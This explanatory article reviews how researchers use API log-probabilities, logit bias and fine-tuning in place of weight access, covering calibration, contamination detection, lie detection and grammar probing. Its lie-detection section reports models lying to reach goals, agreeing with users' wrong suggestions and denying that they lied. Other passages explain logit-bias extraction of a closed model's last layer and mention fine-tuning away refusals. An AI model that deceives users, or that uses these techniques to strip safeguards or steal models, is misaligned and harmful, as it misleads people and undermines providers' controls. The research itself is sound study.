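# Log-probabilities, logit bias and fine-tuning APIs as substitutes for weight access in research

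## What an API offers to researchers without the weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, watch its internal computations and alter them. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. These are called closed models, while open-weight models are those that anyone may download, run and inspect.

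Commercial APIs have also offered three features beyond plain text. Some return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of its output. Some accept a logit bias, a number that makes a chosen word more or less likely. Some let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Companies offered these features to customers building products, and researchers used them as partial substitutes for the weights. The features have since become scarcer. By November 2026, OpenAI's newest models returned no log-probabilities, and OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

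Outside researchers needed substitutes for weight access because the models they most wanted to study were closed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were available only through online interfaces. They found that researchers had dropped some projects, including some on behaviours that only the most capable systems exhibit. Smaller open-weight models can't be used to study those behaviours because they don't exhibit them. Even when a weaker model does show a behaviour, the findings may not hold for a stronger model with different training, and nobody can check without some access to the stronger model.

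Limited access affected some fields less than others. Most evaluations of what models can do were behavioural, as Bucknall and Trager also found, and often required only sending many prompts and collecting the replies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) nonetheless judged the APIs of its day too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that many developers offered sampling and fine-tuning, but researchers often could not access the base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests.

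### From internal vector to next token

Log-probabilities and logit bias both concern a model's last few steps in generating text.

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Computation", for instance, might be the three tokens "com", "put" and "ation". To produce the next token, the model first condenses the whole text so far into one internal vector, a list of numbers whose length is the hidden dimension. Its last layer, the output projection matrix, then multiplies this vector and yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole procedure as

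$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} \cdot g_\theta(p)),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $g_\theta(p)$ the internal vector and $\mathbf{W}$ the output projection matrix. The vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, the hidden dimension runs from 4,096 to 8,192 depending on the size of the model, against a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

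Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has read "Once upon a" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens, with the following invented logits:

| Token | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability | Log-probability |
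|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | −0.41 |
| midnight | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
| hill | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.41 |

The log-probabilities differ from one another by exactly as much as the logits do. Adding 5 to every logit would multiply each $e^z$ by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Log-probabilities therefore reveal the logits up to one unknown constant, which has no effect on what the model writes.

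In the last step, sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model starts again. The API user can set the temperature, which divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises "time" from 66.5% to about 87%, and a temperature of 0 always selects the token with the highest logit. A second setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a given share. A top_p of 0.9 excludes "hill", because "time" and "midnight" already add up to 91%. At any setting, a user who receives only text sees the word "time" but not how probable "midnight" was.

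### What each feature takes in and gives back

Top-k log-probabilities fill in that missing information. The user sends a prompt and chooses $k$, and the API returns the reply along with the $k$ most likely tokens at each position and their log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its older text-completion service, lists a maximum $k$ of five. The service also returns the log-probability of the sampled token, so a response may contain six values per position. It omits the values for the rest of the vocabulary. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suppose that providers withhold the full list mainly because it is large and expensive to send, and perhaps also because it would help a competitor train a copy of the model.

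Log-probabilities can save a researcher thousands of queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), gpt-4o-mini had to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as technology, politics, sports or art. It answered "Art" with a log-probability of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23%; "Sports" came second at 1.39%. One query returned both figures. To estimate the 1.39% from text replies alone, to within about a tenth of its value, a researcher would have to ask the same question about 7,000 times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe this advantage in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, writing that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate performance distributions directly.

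However, a high probability is not evidence that an answer is right. In another of OpenAI's examples, gpt-4o was used to check whether a short biography of Ada Lovelace held enough information to answer a question about her work with Charles Babbage. It gave "True" a probability of 99.59%, although the biography covered the question only in part. The API also reports probabilities for tokens rather than meanings, so a researcher who wants the probability of an answer has to add up the probabilities of every form the answer can take. In an autocomplete example, the word "show" appears twice among the candidates for one position, at 56.18% and 0.03%, presumably because two distinct tokens look alike in print (one may begin with a space).

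Prompt scoring applies the same measurement to text that the researcher wrote. The input is a finished text and the output is the log-probability of each token in it, given the tokens before. Because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a plain sum:

$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Benchmarks often use log-probabilities to score multiple-choice questions. The open-source testing program described in lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Model Backend* sends the model a context and a continuation, such as a question and one of its four possible answers. It gets back the continuation's log-probability and whether the model would have produced that continuation by always taking the most likely token. Repeating this for each answer shows which one the model gives the highest probability.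 Because the model doesn't have to write an answer, the method works even on a base model that would have kept writing instead of choosing a letter.

Prompt scoring requires more from an API than top-k log-probabilities do. It needs a completion endpoint, which accepts bare text and continues it. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* specifies that the endpoint must support both log-probabilities and "echo", the option that returns the prompt along with the continuation. Most current products use chat endpoints, which accept a list of messages, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates* rules these out for tasks that depend on scoring a given text. A chat endpoint may return log-probabilities for its own replies but still offer no way to score a sentence the researcher chooses.

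Logit bias works in the opposite direction, in that the user changes the scores instead of reading them. The input is a prompt and a list of token numbers, each with a value between −100 and 100, and the API adds each value to the logit of its token before the softmax. The output is a reply drawn from the altered distribution. Carlini and colleagues define an API that combines this with top-k log-probabilities as

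$$\mathcal{O}(p, b) = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\log \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} g_\theta(p) + b)\right),$$

with $b$ for the biases, and report that OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens at once.

Adding $b$ to a token's logit multiplies the odds of that token by $e^b$. In the three-token example, a bias of 2 on "hill" raises its probability from 9.0% to 42.2%, level with "time". "Midnight" falls to 15.5%, but "time" is still 2.72 times as likely as "midnight", because a bias on one token doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Even small biases can therefore have a large effect. On a help page, OpenAI describes trying to get the word "microwave" into recipes. A bias of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 3, often failed. A bias of 5 (about 148 times) worked, and 10 (about 22,000 times) produced the word too often. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token. When OpenAI banned both tokens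 for "time", with and without a leading space, the model continued "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of Poe's "The Raven".

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. As OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, each with the reply that the model should have given, and names the model to start from. OpenAI then adjusts the weights on its own servers so that the model becomes more likely to give replies of that kind. The customer gets a name under which to query the new model, some intermediate versions from the last three passes through the data, and figures for loss and accuracy, which measure how closely each version reproduces the examples. The weights never leave OpenAI. (The company calls the starting model a "base model", but it is usually one that already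 follows instructions and refuses some requests, and this matters for much of the research that uses the service.)

The same platform also offered preference fine-tuning, for which the customer supplies prompts with pairs of responses and marks the better one, and reinforcement fine-tuning, for which the customer supplies a programmable grader that scores the model's own attempts. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends GPT-5.6 for new work but lists only older models, from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini lines, for fine-tuning.

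### How this compares with holding the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities used in sampling. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values computed between input and output) and its gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter a chosen result).

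Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and reserve the white box for users who can also write their own loss function, the formula that defines what training should reward. The second classification fits commercial services better, because a fine-tuning API computes gradients and changes weights but shows the customer neither. The customer learns about the fine-tuned model by querying it, as with any other closed model. The table uses Charnock and colleagues' classification.

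| Access | What goes in | What comes out | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | A prompt | A reply | What does the model write in response to this? |
| Top-k logprobs (grey-box) | A prompt | A reply, with the likeliest tokens at each position and their log-probabilities | How close was the model to a different answer? |
| Prompt scoring (grey-box) | A finished text | The log-probability of each of its tokens | How likely is this text? |
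| Logit bias (grey-box) | A prompt and a number to add to each chosen logit | A reply from the altered distribution | What does the model write when its first choice is unavailable? |
| Fine-tuning API (grey-box) | Example conversations | A changed model to query | How does behaviour change after this training? |
| Full weights (white-box) | Any input, and any change to the model | Weights, activations, gradients and all logits | Which internal features cause this behaviour? |

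Everything above the last row concerns behaviour. Log-probabilities show behaviour in finer detail than text does, and fine-tuning shows how it changes under training, but neither gives access to the computation that produces it. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a researcher with log-probabilities can track how the chance of a refusal falls from one wording of the request to the next, long before any reply changes. With a fine-tuning API, they can count how many examples it takes to remove the refusal. To find out what inside the model causes the refusal, they would look for a pattern of activations that accompanies it, suppress that pattern while the model runs, and see whether the refusal goes away. Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability research, which tries to explain how and why a model behaves as it does, often has to both inspect and modify a model's internals.

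Researchers without the weights also lose access to gradients, which an attacker or auditor can use to calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards a forbidden answer. Without gradients, they have to search by trial and error, although sampling probabilities can guide the search. Casper and colleagues list attacks guided in this way among those that grey-box access allows.

Researchers have used these features to learn about one part of a model's internals, the last layer. Carlini and colleagues combined log-probabilities with logit bias to recover the output projection matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. Working at the same time with a very similar method, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Neither method gave access to the earlier layers, which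 compute the internal vector.

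## Measuring a model by the probabilities it gives to text

Researchers have used log-probabilities to study how far to trust a model's answers, whether it trained on a particular text, whether it has just lied, and what it has learned about grammar. Studying trust and lying requires only the log-probabilities of the model's own replies, while studying training data and grammar requires prompt scoring, which gives log-probabilities for text the researcher chooses. The main results for closed models date from 2023, and much of the newer work tests these methods on open-weight models.

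### Calibration

In the Lovelace example, gpt-4o gave a probability of 99.59% to a claim that was only partly true. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are right. Even a calibrated model is wrong on about 1% of the answers to which it gives 99%. One such mistake is therefore little evidence of poor calibration, and researchers look at many answers together.

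To check this, a researcher asks multiple-choice questions with known answers, reads off the probability of each chosen option, and sorts the answers into groups by probability. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

| Answers in the group | Average probability | Share that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 80% (40 answers) | 15 points |
| 30 | 70% | 60% (18 answers) | 10 points |
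| 20 | 40% | 40% (8 answers) | 0 points |

This model is overconfident, most of all where it is nearly certain. The expected calibration error sums up the table by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{probability}_b\right| = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.105$$

A low calibration error doesn't make the probabilities useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a program that guesses at random on true-or-false questions and reports 50% confidence every time has no calibration error. Its probabilities still don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

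Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities from three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Larger models did better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed models a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "(A)". The probabilities from a model with 52 billion parameters were well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

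Further training can worsen a base model's calibration. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. Tian and colleagues explain that RLHF encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, whereas a base model learns to match how often each possible answer occurs. They found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model. An accuracy score would probably not reveal such a change. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it.

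A researcher who has the probabilities can reverse part of the damage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found its RLHF models very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options at 99% and 1%, that temperature lowers the first to about 86%, so it is still the more likely option. The researcher needs questions with known answers to find the right temperature.

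*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between base and instruction-trained models across several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated on four datasets, while instruction-trained models were not. This matters for research through APIs because they seldom offer base models.

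### Whether a model trained on a text

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check directly whether it contained a copyrighted book or the questions of a benchmark. The presence of benchmark questions is called contamination, and it can inflate a model's score because the model may have memorised the answers. Log-probabilities offer indirect evidence because training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it trains on.

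The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable on average. But a dull text can be predictable even if the model has never encountered it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked only at the most surprising tokens. Their hypothesis was that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their method, Min-K% Prob, scores every token of a text, keeps the k% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their log-probabilities:

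$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ is the number of tokens kept. The researchers set $k$ to 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence averages the log-probabilities of its two least likely tokens. Log-probabilities of −3 and −4 give a score of −3.5, while −7 and −9 give −8. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the model trained on the sentence.

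To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues collected 394 Wikipedia articles on events after the start of 2023, which could not have been in the models' training data, and 394 older articles, which very probably were. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five open-weight models, against 0.67 for perplexity, the best of the older methods.

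They also applied it to a closed model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They set the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, and separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. They then scored 100 passages from each of 100 copyrighted books in the Books3 collection. For nearly 90 of the books, the method classified more than half of the passages as training data.

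This evidence is suggestive but falls short of proof for any one book. In both experiments the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones, so the scores may partly reflect unfamiliar names and events. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% also tends to wrongly flag unseen texts made up of common words. The method's advantage was smaller in a later test, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), where Min-K% averaged 62.3 and plain perplexity 62.2 on the shortest passages across five open-weight models. Both lost about four points on paraphrased passages.

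How a developer trains a model also affects the result. Shi and colleagues planted benchmark questions in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, then tried to detect them. On the BoolQ benchmark, the AUC was 0.91, but it dropped to 0.64 when they cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a tenth. A low score may therefore mean only that the model didn't memorise text it was trained on.

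Shi and colleagues also used Min-K% to check whether a version of Llama 2 had forgotten the Harry Potter books after other researchers trained it to unlearn them. They split the first four books into about 1,000 passages and found 188 that had nearly the same score under the altered model as under the original. When they used perplexity instead, they found none. They then gave the altered model the openings of the 188 passages, and GPT-4 rated 5.3% of the resulting continuations as closely resembling the real story.

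Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, wanted a test with a known rate of false alarms. They used the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. A model that memorised the file would tend to assign that order a higher probability than other orders of the same questions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file would have no such tendency.

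The test divides the benchmark into sections, called shards, and scores each shard in its published order and in $m$ random orders. For shard $i$ it computes

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(\text{shuffled order } j).$$

Without contamination, these differences should average zero. A t-test then gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least this high if the model had never trained on the file. A simpler version ranks the published order of the whole benchmark among shuffled orders, but it needs about $10^{11}$ shuffles to reach a p-value of $10^{-11}$.

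Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten test sets. Their test detected every set that appeared ten or more times (p-values of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or less) but none of the three that appeared once (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48). In a further experiment, detection began to be reliable at about four copies. They then audited public models, including LLaMA 2, Mistral and GPT-2 XL, and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was only borderline given how many tests they had run.

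*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and got a different result, flagging every 7-billion-parameter model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma. Oren and colleagues warn that a benchmark with a natural order, such as numbered items, can trigger false alarms. That seems a less likely explanation here, because the Gemma base model should have given a natural order higher probability too. The test also detects only word-for-word copies, so a negative result doesn't rule out training on paraphrases or on the benchmark's sources.

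Both methods require prompt scoring. Without it, one could feed in the text a token at a time and look for each next token among the top five, but the least likely tokens, which matter most to Min-K%, would usually be missing from the list. Researchers found a way to recover them with logit bias, but it takes more queries. The method of Oren and colleagues already needs many. Their audits scored 50 shards in their original order and in 250 shuffles each, a total of 12,550 passages for a single benchmark and model.

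Newer detectors need as much access to probabilities, or more. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, which closed models do not provide. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests another variant on open-weight models from the Mamba, Pythia and LLaMA families. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks its benchmarks for contamination with CoDeC, which measures how a text's log-probability changes when another example comes before it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) raises doubts about whether such detection is reliable for models trained to reason at length.

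### Lie detection

A lie detector can work using only the log-probabilities of a model's replies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered correctly when asked normally. They suspected that a model that had just lied would respond differently to later questions, even unrelated ones.

To detect lies, the researchers start with a conversation that may contain one. They append a yes-or-no question, record the model's answer, return the conversation to its earlier state, and repeat this for 48 questions. Some questions concern lying, some concern facts, and others have no right answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then estimates the probability of a lie from a weighted sum of the answers. The researchers trained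 it on lies and truthful answers from text-davinci-003.

The main version used only the words "yes" and "no". A second version used the difference between their log-probabilities, so it could detect a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, even though the answer was still "yes". The table gives the AUC of both versions on kinds of lie not in the training examples.

| Kind of lie | Questions about lying: words | Questions about lying: logprobs | Questions without a right answer: words | Questions without a right answer: logprobs |
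|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Lies told to reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Lies by fine-tuned models | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Across all the experiments, including one with factual questions, the log-probability version did worse in only three of thirty comparisons. The improvement on questions without a right answer is the most useful, because a more capable liar could learn to answer factual questions normally but would have no obvious way to prepare for nonsense ones. GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when the researchers asked it directly whether it had just told one.

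The detector seems to pick up a tendency to lie more than the lie itself. Its output correlated strongly with how often the model later lied (between 0.84 and 0.96), and it raised false alarms when a prompt encouraged lying but the model had not yet lied. The experiments covered lies that researchers had prompted, trained for or set up a scenario to provoke, but not lies that a model picks up as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

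*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses a similar procedure to predict whether a model's answer is correct. It asks the model follow-up questions about its own answer, takes the probability of "yes" for each, and passes these probabilities to a linear classifier. Because some APIs return no log-probabilities, it also analyses the effect of estimating the probabilities from repeated samples.

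### Grammar, and asking in words

Linguists use sentence pairs to find out which rules a model has learned. The two sentences differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The researcher scores both and subtracts:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{grammatical sentence}) - \log P(\text{ungrammatical sentence})$$

If a model assigns log-probabilities of −22.1 to a grammatical sentence and −26.4 to its ungrammatical counterpart, the difference is 4.3, which makes the grammatical sentence about 74 times as likely under the model. Using almost identical sentences in each pair removes most of the effect of length and rare words, which would otherwise outweigh the effect of grammar. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive difference.

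Asking the model which sentence is better is much easier and works through any chat window. Some linguists had done this with GPT-3 and ChatGPT and concluded from the poor answers that the models lacked basic knowledge of language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether prompting gives the same results as measuring probabilities directly. To measure subject-verb agreement directly, a researcher gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". A prompt instead quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, so the model has to handle a question about language as well as the grammar.

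Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of probabilities with prompting on four tasks: predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging a single sentence and choosing between two sentences. They used three Flan-T5 models from Google and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, although prompting did relatively well for some models, including the larger OpenAI models when they chose the more plausible word. The more a task and its wording differed from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. A bad answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned the rule.

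When choosing models, they left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI returned no token probabilities for them. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI also stopped returning the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), a follow-up, partly revises this result. It tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, as in the earlier study, but asking was more accurate for larger ones, perhaps because they handle the question itself better. Asking a large model is therefore reasonable if the only goal is a high score on grammar.

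Even so, the two methods often disagreed about which sentence was better. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers reflected its own probabilities. They compared the answers with those probabilities and with the probabilities of other models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from how similar the models were. Asking a model therefore doesn't seem to be another way to access its probabilities.

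*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) discusses one possible interpretation of the difference, that a model's judgements about grammar draw on something like factual knowledge, comparable to knowing a recipe, while its probabilities reflect the knowledge it uses to produce language. It also cautions that Song and colleagues based their conclusion on not finding an effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

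### Asking for a confidence score

Asking works better when the researcher wants to know how likely an answer is to be right. Tian and colleagues had models answer factual questions and state a probability for each answer. They compared these with the model's actual probability of giving the answer, which they had to estimate for the closed models by asking each question ten times and counting. The table shows GPT-4's calibration error on three sets of questions: trivia, school science, and questions that invite common misconceptions. (Tian and colleagues describe their error as squared, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.105 in the earlier example.)

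| Source of the probability | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted from ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated with one answer | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated after listing four possible answers | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The stated figures were better calibrated in every column, and listing alternatives helped a lot on the harder questions. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere, and when the first version of Anthropic's Claude gave a single answer, its stated confidence had a larger error than the counted samples on two of the three sets. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, although using twenty for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

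These results don't contradict Hu and Levy, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the facts, while Hu and Levy wanted the model's probabilities. A model can state sensible confidence even if RLHF has distorted those probabilities. Stated confidence can help a user decide which answers to check, but it can't replace the score that Min-K% computes for each token of a book, or the comparison of a benchmark in its published order with shuffled versions.

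### Many texts for one answer, and reasoning before it

Calibration is easy to measure when the answer is a single letter. In open conversation, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the researcher again has to add up every form. Nakkiran and colleagues write the sum, in slightly different notation, as

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=a} p(z \mid x),$$

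where $x$ is the question, $z$ is a complete reply and $B$ is a rule that assigns each reply to an answer. The log-probability of the token "Paris" at the start of a reply covers only one part of this sum.

A reasoning model makes the problem much worse. It writes a long chain of intermediate steps, or trace, before it answers, and the steps largely settle what the answer will be. If $r$ is a trace, the sum becomes

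$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

An API that returned log-probabilities for the final answer would give $P(a \mid x, r)$ only for the one trace the model wrote. Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead it to give answer A a probability of 99%, while the other 40% lead it towards B, so that it gives A only 2%. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60%, but a single run would show near-certainty in either A or B. The probability from a single run measures how strongly the trace supports the answer, but doesn't account for the chance that the model would have written a trace leading to a different answer.

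Nobody can compute the sum exactly because there are too many possible traces. When the developer hides the trace, an outsider can't compute even one term. The only remaining option is to run the model many times and count the answers. This needs no log-probabilities, but the model must generate a full trace for each sample.

Even a good estimate of the sum may be poor evidence that the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated the whole sum by sampling many replies per question and grouping them by meaning, and base models still lost their reliable calibration when they reasoned step by step. To explain this, they argue that training a base model should remove miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a model gives one answer 70% on a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from that answer would reduce its prediction error. But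 the model can make this change only if it can estimate, before its first word, where its reply will end up. That is feasible for a one-word answer and much harder when the answer depends on a calculation the model hasn't yet done. The researchers proved one step of this argument and weaker versions of the others, and their experiments fit its predictions.

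## Recovering the full distribution and the last layer through logit bias

Top-five log-probabilities leave out the very unlikely tokens on which Min-K% depends. Until early 2024, researchers could recover the missing values from OpenAI's API by adding a logit bias to a hidden token, which lifted it into the top five, and then calculating its probability without the bias. Repeating this for every token gave them the full distribution for one prompt, and from the distributions for a few thousand prompts they could recover the model's last layer.

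This method no longer works. It needed an API that reported log-probabilities after applying the logit bias, and OpenAI and Google restricted that combination after researchers told them what it exposed.

### Reading one hidden token

A bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$. If the token has probability $p$ without the bias, the API reports

$$p' = \frac{e^b p}{e^b p + 1 - p}.$$

For example, a token might have a probability of 0.001, too low to appear in the top five. With a bias of 10, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the numerator is 22.03 and the denominator is 23.03, so $p'$ is about 0.957. The token is now the most likely one, and the API returns it with a log-probability of −0.044.

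The researcher knows $b$ and $p'$ and wants $p$. Finlayson's note *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* solves the equation by way of the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{-b}p'}{1-p'}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{e^{-b}p'}{1-p'+e^{-b}p'}.$$

In the example, the reported odds are about 22.05 to 1. Dividing by 22,026 gives odds of 0.001001, or a probability of 0.001. A researcher can therefore find the probability of any one token with a single call.

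The bias has to be large enough to bring the token into the top five, but if it is too large, $p'$ gets so close to 1 that rounding erases the information about the original probability. With a bias of 20, the same token would have a $p'$ of 0.999998. An API that rounded to four decimal places would report this as 1, as it would for any other token with an original probability above about 0.00004.

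On a completion endpoint, this trick could replace prompt scoring. A researcher would send the opening of a passage, bias the token that comes next, calculate that token's original probability, and then repeat the process one token further on. A 500-token passage would take 500 calls, compared with one call using the "echo" option. The researcher would pay for about 125,000 input tokens, because each call has to include all the text so far.

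Researchers also used logit bias in this way for ordinary experiments. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested how well models reason about what people think other people believe, and it needed the log-probabilities of a few candidate answers. The interfaces to Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM let the researchers request these directly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they gave every candidate a bias of 100 and limited the reply to one token. A bias that large hides the candidates' total probability, but it preserves their relative probabilities because each candidate gets the same bias.

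### Four tokens per call

Recovering one token per call takes 100,000 calls per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Because the API returns five values at a time, a researcher could bias five tokens at once and solve for them together, which cuts the number to 20,000. Finlayson's note derives the formula for this too, but Finlayson and colleagues found it severely unstable in practice. The five biased tokens take up almost all the probability, and the formula depends on the tiny remainder, which rounding distorts.

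They fixed this by giving up one of the five places to a reference token, the one that the model ranks first without any bias. The researcher sends the prompt once with no bias and notes the log-probability of the reference token, $\log p_R$. In each later call, they bias four other tokens by a large amount $b$, which brings all four into the top five alongside the reference token. The original log-probability of each biased token $i$ is then

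$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - b - \log p'_R + \log p_R,$$

where the values marked with a prime come from the call with the bias. The formula works because the softmax divides every token by the same total. The bias changes that total by an unknown amount, but it affects $\log p'_i$ and $\log p'_R$ equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

Suppose the reference token has a log-probability of −0.50 with no bias. The researcher adds a bias of 12 to four tokens, and the API returns −1.70 for the reference token and −3.20 for one of the four. That token's original log-probability is −3.20 − 12 + 1.70 − 0.50 = −14.00, a probability of about one in 1.2 million. Estimating this probability by counting samples would take many millions of replies.

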